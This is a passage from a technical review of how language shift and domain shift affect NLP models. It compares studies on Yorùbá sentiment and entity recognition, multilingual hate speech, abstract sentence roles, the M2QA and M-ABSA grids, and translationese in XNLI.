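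The averages also depend on which languages are included. Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based creole, and the model trained on IMDB scored 84.0% on it but only 66.4% to 71.3% on the other three languages. Without Pidgin, the average is 69.6% for training on IMDB, 73.7% for tweets and 77.3% for English reviews of Nigerian films. So tweets and IMDB appear tied only when Pidgin is included. The reviews of Nigerian films still beat tweets without it, by margins ranging from 0.5 points in Igbo to 6.8 in Yorùbá.

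Shode and colleagues then machine-translated the English training reviews into each test language. Training on the 1,300 translated reviews raised the average from 79.5% to 86.4%, only 2.3 points below the models trained on human translations. Even 410 machine-translated reviews gave 83.6%. The machine translations overlapped little with human ones, and Yorùbá scored only 3.53 out of 100. But native speakers judged that 89.5% of the Yorùbá translations kept the original sentiment, and sentiment classification requires little more than that. Shode and colleagues warn that the method may fail for tasks such as question answering, where a translation error can change the answer.

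Machine translation also produces something close to a two-by-two, with the training data varied instead of the test data. Before translation, training on IMDB reviews gave scores 6.3 points lower than training on reviews of Nigerian films. After translation, the gap was about 1.5 points, calculated from the scores for the four languages (the paper reports a lower IMDB average that does not match these scores and would make the gap 3.4). The domain difference therefore lowered scores more when the language also differed, which is a positive interaction under the formula given earlier. This may be noise, since the two averages for English training data have margins of ±2.2 and ±2.9.

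### What the Yorùbá entity scores contain

The average of 70.6 for Yorùbá news includes the news test itself, where the model faced no shift and scored 88.0. The average over the other five domains is 67.1. The paper is unclear about which tests the English figure of 64.9 covers. The caption of its results chart refers to the YoNER domains, which do not include news, but the discussion lists news among the Yorùbá targets. If the English figure excludes news, the gap over the same five domains is 2.2 points instead of 5.7.

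Differences in annotation could produce a gap of that size. The annotators of the five new domains followed the guidelines of the project that labelled the Yorùbá news. The English news came from a different project with its own guidelines, so a model trained on it may have learned slightly different rules about where a name begins and ends. That model was also trained on fewer African names. The Yorùbá news comes from *MasakhaNER 2.0*, a collection in 20 African languages, and the researchers chose it partly because it is rich in African places and cultural entities. In this task, it is hard to separate a model's knowledge of local names from its knowledge of the language.

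The per-domain scores show again why a source drop can mislead. Measuring the target drop properly requires a good model trained on each domain, but 200 training sentences per domain were too few to produce one. The model trained only on blogs scored 5.7 on blogs. A model trained on all five domains together (1,000 sentences) averaged 78.0 and can serve as a rough reference.

| Test domain | From Yorùbá news | From all five domains | Source drop from news (88.0) | Approximate target drop |
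|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 77.2 | 89.6 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Blogs | 59.1 | 76.1 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Film dialogue | 50.7 | 53.7 | 37.4 | 3.0 |
| Radio | 70.5 | 90.8 | 17.6 | 20.4 |
| Wikipedia | 77.9 | 79.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 |

Film dialogue has the largest source drop and almost the smallest target drop, so it seems to be a hard test for any model, at least with this little training data. The labels may be part of the reason, because annotators often disagreed about the exact boundaries of names in films. Their agreement was 0.30 for films, 0.40 for blogs and about 0.6 for the other domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By contrast, a model trained partly on radio does very well on radio, so the 20-point loss from news looks like a real failure to transfer.

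Spelling is another possible cause. Yorùbá marks tone with accents, which film transcripts may leave out. In *Robust Yorùbá Named Entity Recognition through Simple Mixed Training*, removing the tone marks from Yorùbá news lowered a fine-tuned XLM-R-base's score from 83.2 to 58.4, with language and domain unchanged. Mixing in a little English made no difference. Training on an equal mix of marked and unmarked text raised the score on unmarked text to 84.2. If missing marks were the main problem in film dialogue, training partly on film dialogue should have helped more than it did, though 200 sentences may not have been enough.

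### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The smaller training dataset gave better results in both studies, so size doesn't explain why English did better in one and worse in the other. Training on 1,300 English reviews of Nigerian films worked better than training on much larger sets of tweets or IMDB reviews, and training on Yorùbá news worked better than training on twice as much English news. Size does matter when a dataset is tiny. In several cases, the entity model did better after training on a large English dataset than on 200 Yorùbá sentences, even when those sentences came from the test domain.

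The results of the two studies are the opposite of what pretraining coverage of the source language would suggest. AfriBERTa had no English in its pretraining data, but English was the better source in the film-review study, while AfroXLMR-large-76L builds on XLM-R, which was pretrained on a great deal of English, and English was the worse source in the entity study. The entity study gives clearer evidence about coverage of the target language. XLM-R-large, which had no Yorùbá in its pretraining data, averaged 62.2 after fine-tuning on the Yorùbá news, 8 points below AfroXLMR-large-76L.

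A change of language probably also harms entity recognition more than sentiment classification. A sentiment classifier can get a review right by recognising a few strongly positive or negative words, whereas entity recognition requires a decision about every word, and many of the names are local. Neither study can test for this difference because each used only one task.

Closeness of domain is the best-supported explanation. The English reviews came from the same pool as the test data, while the English news was no closer than the Yorùbá news to Yorùbá blogs or film dialogue. When the English source matched the test data less closely, as with IMDB, its advantage over tweets disappeared, even though the task and model were the same.

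Both studies also used English as the only other language. *MasakhaNER 2.0* found that the choice of source language significantly affects entity recognition in African languages, so a different source language could have changed either result.

### Hate speech in 14 languages

Studies with many source languages avoid that limitation. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B separately on hate-speech data in 14 languages, including Turkish, Urdu, Korean and German, and tested every model on all 14 test sets. They cut the larger datasets to about 9,000 training posts, half of them hateful, so that English wouldn't do better just because it had more data. Five languages had less data, and Persian had only about 1,000 hateful posts.

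Models trained and tested in the same language scored between 75 and 96 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes with equal weight. Models tested in a different language from their training language scored much lower. When Bokaei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, macro-F1 averaged 82 within a language and 51 across languages. With both models, the languages formed the same five groups, with good transfer within each. One group was English, French, Spanish and German, and another was Urdu, Hindi and Bengali.

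Bokaei and colleagues tested three possible predictors of the transfer score over the 182 pairs of different languages. Similarity in grammar and ancestry, taken from a database of language features, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the score. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap between the years when the posts were collected, over the pairs with known dates, and −0.19 for difference in training size. Some pairs with strong transfer didn't fit the pattern. The model trained on Arabic scored 80 on Persian and the one trained on Indonesian scored 79, about the same as the model trained on Persian, although the three languages belong to different families.

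An inability to read the test language can't fully explain the average gap of 31 points. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B scored 85 on the English test without any hate-speech training, so it could read English. After fine-tuning on any of the ten languages other than English, Spanish, French and German, Gemma-3-4B scored between 41 and 64 on the same test. The fine-tuning seems to have taught it something about hate speech that did not hold in the English dataset.

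One candidate is the definition of hate speech. In the Turkish dataset, a hateful post must target, threaten or incite violence against people because of some identifying trait. The Urdu definition also covers profanity and insults directed at individuals. Bokaei and colleagues print a Malay post, labelled as hate, which complains that car drivers squeeze motorcyclists on the road. A model trained on the Turkish definition could reasonably label that post harmless, and the test would count this as an error. The difference in definitions is a change in P(Y|X), and it could occur just as easily between two English datasets.

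Merging the labels may have made this worse. Bokaei and colleagues kept only the "hate" label from each dataset and treated everything else as not hateful. Some datasets label offensive or abusive posts separately, so those posts were counted as not hateful. Other datasets have only "hate" and "not hate", so annotators had to label a vicious insult as one or the other.

The languages that are grouped together also have datasets with similar origins and dates. The English, French, Spanish and German data come from collections linked to one research group and cover 2016 to 2023. The English and French data share a definition and labels. Turkish is unrelated to German, but its data cover the same years, and in the Gemma-3 results German is the best foreign source for Turkish and Turkish transfers best to German. Linguistic similarity can't explain this result, but the matching dates might.

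Mixing the datasets produced the most telling result. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one LLaMA model on all 14 datasets together, its score on Persian fell from 80 to 64, and its scores on Malay, Bengali and Hindi fell by 12 to 16 points. The training data still included the Persian posts. Larger datasets may have outweighed them, but the Persian score was still 13 points lower when every language contributed the same number of posts. Conflicting labels would explain this well. Training only on the languages in a group avoided these drops and raised most scores by 1 to 6 points. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent starting scores for Hindi and Bengali.

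Bokaei and colleagues inspected examples and found that recognition of explicit slurs and death wishes often transferred even between distant languages, while recognition of sarcasm and historical allusions did not. For example, a model trained on Persian recognised a blunt French death threat. This is limited evidence, because they looked at selected examples and only some of the datasets label implicit hate. The same pattern might also appear when a model trained on one English forum is tested on another.

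### Sentence roles in research papers

Definitions of hate vary, so a task with more standard labels should give a cleaner test. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) trained models to label each sentence of an abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. They took the labels from the section headings that many medical journals print in abstracts, then removed the headings. They tested four models on all 81 pairs of training and test languages, drawn from nine languages. With Qwen2.5-3B, macro-F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) averaged 0.611 within a language and 0.525 across languages.

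The kind of language similarity that worked best for hate speech had almost no correlation with Qwen's transfer scores here (−0.042). Yamauchi and Katsurai had more success with a measure of how similarly abstracts are organised in the two languages, which combines label frequency, label order, section length and similar features. Its correlation with transfer scores was 0.343 for Qwen and ranged from 0.308 to 0.372 across all four models.

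However, some datasets make better sources than others, and a model's score in its own training language was a better predictor than either measure, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.86. When Yamauchi and Katsurai controlled for this, the combined measure of organisation stayed significant in only two of the four models, and similarity of label frequencies in three. Even these results may be too optimistic, because the tests treat all 72 pairs of different languages as independent, although every language appears in 16 of them.

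The label frequencies differ greatly between languages. The Russian abstracts contain no background sentences, and the Chinese ones contain only four out of 24,649. A model trained on Chinese has almost no chance to learn the background label. If it never uses that label, its F1 for background is zero and its macro-F1 over the five labels cannot exceed 0.8. This may help explain why a model trained on Japanese scored 0.642 on Chinese, while one trained on Chinese scored only 0.451 on Japanese. It can't fully explain the gap, because a model trained on Chinese scored 0.655 on Indonesian, among the best results, and the Indonesian abstracts also contain background sentences.

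Much of this apparent language shift is a change in the frequency of labels, which the first section called P(Y). It is uncertain whether the languages themselves cause this change. Yamauchi and Katsurai had only one collection of abstracts per language, and they acknowledge that the differences may come from the journals, disciplines and databases. All the English abstracts were from medicine or the life sciences, whereas about 63% of the Portuguese ones were from the health sciences. The Chinese, Russian, Italian and Indonesian abstracts came from the same database, but only the Chinese and Russian ones lack background sentences, so the database alone can't explain the differences. Still, these data aren't enough to tell whether Russian researchers generally omit the background or did so here because the sampled journals required it.

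The datasets ranged from 434 Indonesian abstracts to 20,000 English ones. French was among the weakest sources despite having 11,210, which makes dataset size a less likely explanation for the weak results.

### Word senses with training size held fixed

In a study of word meaning, Goworek and Dubossarsky showed how dataset details can create a false benefit from multilingual training. They also compared training languages directly. In their main task, a model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For the comparison, they gave XLM-R 8,750 training examples in English, French or German, so training set size cannot explain any differences between those three languages.

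Changing language between training and testing did not always lower scores. On one French test, the French-trained model scored 73.7% and the English-trained model scored 84.1%. On another French test, they scored 65.5% and 65.6%. In German, the German-trained model did better than the English-trained one, scoring 74.1% against 69.3%. The target drop for moving from English to French (the French-trained model's score minus the English-trained model's) was therefore −10.4 points on the first French test and about zero on the second.

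Goworek and Dubossarsky credit the quality of the English training data, including how carefully annotators worked and how finely they divided word senses. The test results support giving datasets this much weight. The English-trained model scored 89.2% on one English test and 68.9% on the other, a difference of 20 points with no change of language. In the collection with the easier English test, its score was only 5 points lower in French and 11 lower in Chinese than in English. The two collections came from different sources. People agreed on 95% of the items when building the easier English test, while average human accuracy on the harder one was 80%.

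The amount of pretraining text in the test language predicted transfer better than grammatical similarity did, although it did not predict scores on the harder collection. Goworek and Dubossarsky also found that the two predictors were highly correlated. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, they used MuRIL, a model pretrained only on English and 16 Indian languages. Fine-tuning it on French, German or Chinese still improved its performance on Hindi. The model apparently learned something about the task from languages absent from its pretraining data and could apply it to a language it had been pretrained on.

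The amount of pretraining text may also explain part of the hate-speech result. Bokaei and colleagues did not include it among their predictors. If languages similar to English also tend to have more pretraining text, some of the effect attributed to linguistic similarity may come from pretraining. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that similarity matters more for grammatical tasks and pretraining more for tasks about meaning. That would fit the weak effect of similarity for sentence roles, but it makes the strong effect for hate speech harder to explain without such a confounder.

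### Choosing a source and explaining a failure

These studies help in choosing training data. For Yorùbá reviews of Nigerian films, machine-translating English reviews of Nigerian films was the best option that needed no new labels. For Yorùbá entity recognition, the news data was a better starting point than English news, but training on 200 labelled sentences from each of five domains scored about 11 points higher on those domains. Someone building a hate-speech classifier should be wary of adding every available dataset, and should read the label definitions before considering language families. It also seems sensible to prefer a dataset on which models do well in its own language, although Yamauchi and Katsurai did not test this as a selection method.

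A developer choosing between training sources doesn't need to know why one works better than another. If Urdu posts produce a better classifier than English ones, the developer can use them whether the reason is grammar, annotation or similar insults. The cause matters when the developer wants to know whether the result will hold for a new dataset. If a model trained on English news did worse on Yorùbá blogs because the news annotators marked names differently, relabelling the news would help, but it wouldn't if the language were the cause.

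To find the cause, researchers would have to change one property of the source data and keep the rest the same. Machine translation came close to this in the film-review study, since it changed the language of the training reviews but kept their labels and subject. However, the researchers had no English tweets as a source, so they could not measure how language interacts with the shift from tweets to reviews. In the entity study, English and Yorùbá data exist for several matching domains, but they come from projects with different labelling rules. Covering every combination of language and domain under the same rules requires a dataset built for the purpose, such as the question-answering benchmark M2QA.

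## Grids with every language in every domain

A grid design has data for every combination of the chosen languages and domains, all labelled under the same rules. None of the studies in the previous section had one. Even a two-by-two grid needs data in all four cells, and a recent study shows why the fourth can't be worked out from the other three by subtraction.

### What a missing cell hides

In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an older model, on OLID, an English dataset of offensive posts. They then tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, and on MLMA it was 0.431 for English, 0.366 for French and 0.254 for Arabic. They attribute the drop of 0.364 from OLID to the English posts in MLMA to the change of dataset, and the further drops from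 English of 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic to language. They conclude that the dataset matters far more than the language.

The grid has no French or Arabic posts from OLID. Without them, we don't know how a change of language alone would affect this model, because the French and Arabic figures both come from MLMA, where it was already failing in English. About 88% of the English posts in MLMA count as offensive, so a program that called every post offensive would score 0.469 on them. It would score 0.443 on the French posts and 0.421 on the Arabic ones. The fine-tuned model scored lower than this program in all three languages.

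The conclusion also depends on the baseline used to measure the drop. Ren and colleagues later trained a model on half of the MLMA posts in all three languages, plus some posts from OLID, and it scored 0.538 in English, 0.637 in French and 0.679 in Arabic. Against these scores, the original model loses 0.107 in English, 0.271 in French and 0.425 in Arabic. The change of dataset now accounts for 0.107 of each loss, and language adds 0.164 in French and 0.318 in Arabic, so language appears to matter more. Both calculations assume that the two effects add up, and checking this would require a score for the missing cell.

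The "dataset effect" is also broader than domain shift because it includes differences in labelling. To match OLID's labels, Ren and colleagues counted every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so even a post labelled only "fearful" counted as offensive. A proper grid would use the same labelling rules throughout.

### Amazon reviews in four languages

Waldis and Gurevych had a full grid in one dataset, which contains Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and music in each of four languages (English, German, French and Japanese). Their study has eleven classification tasks. Four withhold topics, three withhold domains, and the other four come from splitting each of two multilingual datasets once by language and once by domain or topic.

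To test language shift, they withheld one language and trained on others, with the product groups mixed. They tested domain shift the same way, withholding one product group and mixing the languages. They rotated the withheld part so that each language and each product group was the test set exactly once, which took three or four folds, and repeated every run with three random seeds. For comparison, they trained and tested on in-distribution splits of the same size. Because every language is used as the test set, the resulting performance drops are closer to target drops than to source drops.

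The table gives F1 scores for three multilingual models. In the "frozen" rows, Waldis and Gurevych left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it.

| Model | In distribution | Language shift | Domain shift | Language drop | Domain drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 87.0 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| XLM-R | 91.0 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
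| Multilingual DeBERTa-v3 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Multilingual BERT, frozen | 76.3 | 67.5 | 73.3 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| XLM-R, frozen | 86.2 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Multilingual DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 85.5 | 78.7 | 83.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

The language drop is more than three times the domain drop with multilingual BERT, but it almost disappears with multilingual DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa-v3's domain drop is 0.4 points larger than its language drop, a difference too small to interpret because the model's scores varied by about a point between runs on average. Much of the language problem therefore lay in multilingual BERT itself, and testing only that model would have led to the conclusion that language is the main problem for review classifiers.

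This looks like the selective change described in the first section. Switching from multilingual BERT to multilingual DeBERTa-v3 cut the language drop by 8.5 points and the domain drop by only 1.4. Part of that difference could arise because the language drop was larger to begin with, but the pattern remains in relative terms. If we treat F1 as roughly the share of correct answers, language shift raised the number of errors by 72% for multilingual BERT and 10% for multilingual DeBERTa-v3, while domain shift raised it by 20% and 15%.

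The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, because the two models differ in architecture, vocabulary and pretraining. Comparing each model's frozen and fully fine-tuned rows is more informative, since only the training method differs. For multilingual DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuning the whole model instead of a small classifier reduced the extra errors caused by language shift from 47% to 10%, while those caused by domain shift barely changed (13% and 15%). Perhaps full fine-tuning on reviews in several languages taught the model to treat praise alike in all of them. But the other two models don't show this pattern. Full fine-tuning reduced the extra errors from both shifts for XLM-R and increased both for multilingual BERT.

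These results suggest that the two shifts are distinct, but they come from one model and a mild domain shift. They also show only half of a double dissociation, because nothing in the table repairs the domain drop while leaving the language drop unchanged.

The study doesn't show how the two shifts combine, either. Waldis and Gurevych could have withheld Japanese and music together and tested on Japanese music reviews, but they report only the separate tests. The models were also trained on more than one language, so their performance may drop less on a new language than that of a model fine-tuned only on English.

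### Political comments and the frequency of labels

The second multilingual dataset contains comments for or against political proposals in German, French and Italian. It covers 12 topics, such as the economy, so its domain shift is a change of topic within a single kind of text. Multilingual BERT scored 67.6 in distribution, 62.0 on a new language and 63.9 on a new topic, drops of 5.6 and 3.7. Multilingual DeBERTa-v3 scored 72.2, 69.8 and 69.3, drops of 2.4 and 2.9. Again, the language drop was larger than the topic drop for the older model but not for the newer one. For XLM-R, the paper gives two different in-distribution scores, 66.3 and 58.6, so its drops are uncertain.

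The domain drops in the English tasks vary far more than any of these. The English version of DeBERTa-v3 fell from 93.9 to 93.4 when the product group of Amazon reviews changed, from 63.3 to 29.6 in the stance-detection task mentioned earlier, and from 95.4 to 55.6 in textual entailment, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Waldis and Gurevych suggest that this comes from the differences in label frequency described in the first section, which have little to do with the text itself. The difference is 70.8 for stance and 12.8 for entailment, while the reviews have none. A model fine-tuned on data in which one label is common may keep predicting that label where it is rare. In support of this, they found that ChatGPT, with only four labelled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning on the task, did at least as well as the fine-tuned models on the tasks with domain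 shift but worse on those with topic shift. The comparison is not clean, because ChatGPT was much larger and may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

Label frequencies can't be the full explanation. Entailment had a much smaller difference in labels than stance, but a larger drop. In a task that asks which of two arguments is better, the same model lost 10.6 points on new topics, although the label difference was only 0.1. The stance and entailment "domains" are also separate datasets, whereas the reviews all come from one collection. Changing domain lowered scores by half a point within one collection and by 34 to 40 points between collections. The same problem made the hate-speech results hard to interpret, and here it arises without any change of language.

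### Nine cells of natural text

*M2QA* (Engländer, Sterz and colleagues, 2024) covers three languages (German, Turkish and Chinese) in each of three domains (creative writing, product reviews and news), with 1,500 questions per combination and 13,500 in total. A model reads a passage and a question, then either marks the shortest piece of the passage that answers the question or replies that there is no answer. Two in five questions have no answer in the passage.

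All the passages were originally written in the language being tested, because translations have a narrower vocabulary and unnatural phrasing, and carry over the culture of the original. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 recent benchmarks, found that 56% of dataset-language combinations were translations.

The questions were fairly cheap to produce. Engländer and colleagues hired 162 crowdworkers, rejected the work of 31 as poor, and paid £9 for a session of 11 or 12 passages with five questions each. At that rate, 2,700 passages cost a little over £2,000, before fees and rejected work. Finding text they could legally share was harder. They took the German creative writing from six freely available books in the Gutenberg collection, and the Turkish and Chinese creative writing from Wattpad, a website where people publish their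 own stories. Moving from German to Turkish or Chinese creative writing therefore changes the kind of text as well as the language, from published books to web fiction, even though the domain label stays the same.

The training data also limits what the grid can show. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on SQuAD 2.0, a set of English questions about Wikipedia articles. No cell of M2QA is in English or contains Wikipedia text, so every cell is a joint shift of language and domain. The grid can show whether the gap between news and creative writing is the same in German and Turkish, but not the drop from language alone or from domain alone, both of which the interaction formula requires.

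XQuAD, which has Wikipedia questions translated into several languages, roughly fills one of these gaps. The same fine-tuned model scored 71.9 on XQuAD in English, 53.6 in German and 48.7 in Turkish, so language shift alone lowered its score by 18 points in German and 23 in Turkish. On the answerable news questions in M2QA, it scored 41.0 in German and 41.7 in Turkish, a further drop of 12.6 and 7.0 points from Wikipedia to news. These further drops include the effect of any difference in how people wrote the two benchmarks' questions, and the drop for English news remains unknown.

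Engländer and colleagues tried to isolate each shift, but they gave GPT-3.5 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning a model. To test language shift, they used five examples from the target domain in another language, and the average F1 was 49.5. To test domain shift, they used five examples in the target language from another domain, and the average was 50.0. With examples from English Wikipedia, which match neither the target language nor the target domain, it was 52.4.

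Examples that match in one respect are unlikely to be worse than examples that match in none. The result is probably due to the instructions, which also changed. In the domain test, they were in the target language, which lowered the average from 53.1 to 46.4 even without any examples. The paper also contradicts itself about which prompt language was used with which test language. These results are evidence about prompting GPT-3.5, but they don't provide the missing drops for a fine-tuned model.

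### How missing spaces looked like a failure of transfer

The most striking result in M2QA at first was for Chinese. XLM-R scored 39.7 on answerable questions about Chinese news, close to its scores in German and Turkish, but only 0.1 on creative writing and 0.7 on reviews. This looks like an extreme interaction between language and domain, in which the model can handle Chinese and creative writing separately but not together.

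Engländer and colleagues traced much of it to spaces between words. Chinese doesn't need them, and the stories and reviews have none, but the news texts in this dataset do. The lack of spaces caused two separate faults.

The first was in the scoring. The standard F1 for this task splits text at spaces and counts how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Chinese is written without spaces, so a whole answer counts as one word, and an answer that is one character too long gets no credit. When Engländer and colleagues used a program to split the Chinese text into words, the score on creative writing rose from 0.11 to 8.78. Some prompted models gained even more. One version of GPT-3.5 went from 18.9 to 46.9 on Chinese news.

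The second fault was in the model. XLM-R had learned from the English training data to pick answers that begin and end at a space. In a Chinese passage without spaces, it either returned the whole passage or predicted that there was no answer. Adding spaces between the words raised the creative writing score again, from 8.78 to 25.24, and the reviews score from 8.82 to 22.11.

The effect on the apparent interaction is large. In German, XLM-R scored 10.6 points lower on creative writing than on news. The last column shows how much larger this gap was in Chinese.

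| Treatment of the Chinese data | News | Creative writing | Gap | Gap minus German gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text and scoring | 39.7 | 0.1 | 39.6 | 29.0 |
| Corrected scoring | 41.0 | 8.8 | 32.3 | 21.7 |
| Corrected scoring, spaces added to creative writing | 41.0 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| Corrected scoring, spaces added to both | 28.4 | 25.2 | 3.1 | −7.4 |

Most of the 29-point difference disappears once both texts have spaces. Re-spacing the news text as well worsens its score and changes the sign of the remaining difference. The added spaces probably differ from those already in the news text, so neither of the last two rows is clearly the right one.

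The failure depends on whether the text has spaces, which varied with the combination of language and domain. One could argue that this is still a language failure, since Chinese is normally written without spaces, but the model did much better on Chinese news only because that text happened to have them. An analyst who looked only at the nine scores would have called the result an interaction.

### A reversal that survives the correction

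Even after the scoring is fixed, the domain with the higher score still varies by language. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did better on reviews than on creative writing in German (42.2 against 37.7) and Turkish (57.3 against 44.3), but better on creative writing in Chinese (48.2 against 40.5 under the corrected scoring). Llama 3 and Aya 23, two openly available models, show the same reversal between Turkish and Chinese. The fine-tuned XLM-R does too once the Chinese text has spaces, though its gap in Chinese is only 3 points.

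As explained earlier, no change of scale can remove a reversal like this. But the reversal may have nothing to do with transfer, so it doesn't establish that language and domain affect transfer jointly. The Chinese reviews may be harder to ask clear questions about, or the Chinese crowdworkers may have written harder questions about them. The source of the stories is a less likely cause, because both the Turkish and the Chinese stories come from Wattpad.

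M2QA includes neither human scores nor models fine-tuned on each combination of language and domain, so it can't show whether low scores come from harder questions or poor transfer. Annotation errors could also contribute. Engländer and colleagues inspected 50 German questions that GPT-3.5 had consistently failed and found inconsistent annotations in 22% of them. They didn't report the same check for Chinese.

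### Separate modules for language and domain

If a model's knowledge of a language were separable from its knowledge of a domain, developers could train one module for Turkish and another for news, then combine them to handle Turkish news. Engländer and colleagues tested this with adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In their first version, they trained domain adapters on English text and combined them with existing language adapters. In the second, called MAD-X², they trained both kinds together, switching language and domain from batch to batch. The answerable column in the table averages the results for the three languages, using the original scoring.

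| Method | F1, all questions | F1, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| XLM-R with extra training on English domain text | 36.4 | 11.2 |
| Language adapters plus English domain adapters | 41.4 | 16.0 |
| MAD-X² | 41.9 | 16.9 |
| Always replying "no answer" | 40.0 | 0.0 |

The adapters raised the overall score by replying "no answer" more often, but they found far fewer of the answers that existed. Turkish creative writing was the best test of combining modules, because MAD-X² had trained on Turkish and on creative writing but never on the two together. It scored 4.0 on the answerable questions there, compared with 22.7 for plain XLM-R. These results don't support the idea that the two kinds of knowledge can be stored separately and combined, although one method's failure is weak evidence that no method would work.

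Extra training on English domain text, a common remedy for domain shift, harmed performance in German and Turkish more than in English. Before fine-tuning XLM-R on SQuAD 2.0, Engländer and colleagues trained it for 100,000 extra steps to predict hidden words in English text from one domain, such as news. The score on the English SQuAD 2.0 test barely changed, going from 74.7 to 73.4. On XQuAD, the score fell from 71.9 to 67.3 in English, from 53.6 to 37.3 in German, and from 48.7 to 16.9 in Turkish. The gap between English and Turkish grew from 23 points to 50.

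Engländer and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its ability in other languages while it trained only on English. If so, a remedy aimed at domain shift made language shift worse, and developers who apply it to a multilingual model should test every language afterwards. The criterion of different remedies requires that the training repair some of the domain drop, but M2QA has no English cells, so we can't tell whether it did.

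### Grids since 2025

The scores in both studies are out of date. Developers have replaced multilingual BERT, XLM-R and GPT-3.5 with much stronger models, and a drop of 9 or 30 points in an old model doesn't predict the drop in a current one. The studies' design problems still apply to any new grid.

The largest later grid is *M-ABSA* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It covers reviews and comments in 21 languages and seven domains, including restaurants, phones and online courses, for 147 cells with about 2,000 sentences each. The task is to find what a sentence gives an opinion about and whether the opinion is favourable. The researchers translated English sentences by machine and had people correct certain errors, so each domain has the same content in every language. This avoids the mismatch between German books and Turkish web fiction, but the text in every language except English is translated.

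M-ABSA also has English data in every domain, which M2QA lacks. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual text-generation model, on each domain's English data and tested it on the same domain in the other languages. The drop from English to another language varied widely by domain. From English to German, F1 fell by 3.1 points for restaurants, 11.6 for food, 22.5 for hotels and 30.5 for phones. A single figure for the English-to-German drop would therefore mean little, even with one model and nearly equal amounts of data.

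Some of this variation may come from the annotation. In six of the domains, many opinions are about something the sentence doesn't name, and the correct answer is then "NULL" in every language. The phone data have no such cases, so the model must always find a translated term, which could explain why phones have the largest German drop. Translation also adds noise. Wu and colleagues put brackets around the terms before translating so that they could find them afterward. When they translated a sample without the brackets, 82% of the German terms came out the same, but only 60% of the Swahili ones. A low score in Swahili may therefore partly reflect doubtful labels.

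Wu and colleagues also tested domain shift within English and within Chinese, by training on one domain and testing on the others. Transfer worked better between similar domains, such as restaurants and hotels, than between less similar ones, such as phones and hotels. But their main experiments keep the two shifts separate, so they don't show what happens when a model trained on English restaurant reviews is tested on German hotel reviews. The researchers also prompted larger models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but didn't fine-tune them.

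*Multi-domain Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Industry* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, a newer generative model, on three of the M-ABSA domains. It used training data in many languages at once, so the language scores don't measure transfer to an unseen language. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) used XLM-R-large and Llama 3.2 1B to recognise texts by the same author. Training on more languages improved results in new languages and new domains, but slightly worsened them in the English domains that the models had trained on. One remedy therefore helped with both shifts, which counts against the criterion of different remedies.

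By contrast, *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that gains from training models to answer the same question alike in different languages mostly disappeared when the test questions came from different areas of knowledge than the training questions. This happened even when both sets of questions were multiple-choice, and the study controlled for which languages each set covered. So a remedy for differences between languages may work only in the domain where developers applied it.

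As of October 2026, no published study appears to fine-tune a current generative model on one language in one domain and report its scores under language shift, domain shift and both together. M-ABSA has the data for such a test, but all its non-English text is translated.

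## Tests that change the language and keep the content

Most parallel test sets consist of English items and their translations into other languages. A German translation has the same topic and correct answer as its English original, so any drop in score seems to come from the change of language alone. The translated reviews of Nigerian films use this design.

However, translation sometimes introduces mistakes, and it changes the style of a text as well as its language, which is one reason M2QA was built without it. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) trained small language models on English machine-translated from 24 languages. All predicted ordinary English less well than a model trained on the same amount of original English. The models also predicted each other's training text better when their source languages had similar grammar. Translated English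 is thus a variety of English with its own dialects, and moving to it from original English is a shift within one language, much like a change of domain.

Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from XNLI, a test of textual entailment in 15 languages. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). Annotators wrote and labelled the items in English. Professional translators then translated them into the 14 other languages, and each item kept its original label.

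### Training on translated text

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, tested whether translated style affects the scores. They fine-tuned XLM-R on five versions of one English training set: the original, two machine translations (one into Spanish, one into Finnish), and two back-translations (one into Spanish and back into English, the other into Finnish and back). All five had the same number of examples, so extra data could not explain any difference in scores.

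After training on original English, XLM-R scored 90.4% on the English XNLI items and averaged 80.4% over the 14 translations. The other four training sets raised that average to between 82.4% and 82.9%, while the English score fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Back-translated English helped about as much as Spanish or Finnish data, although it contains no foreign text. Finnish data also raised the scores in Urdu and Swahili. A match in style explains these gains better than a match in language does. Earlier researchers had credited the match in language when they found that translating the training data into the test language improves results.

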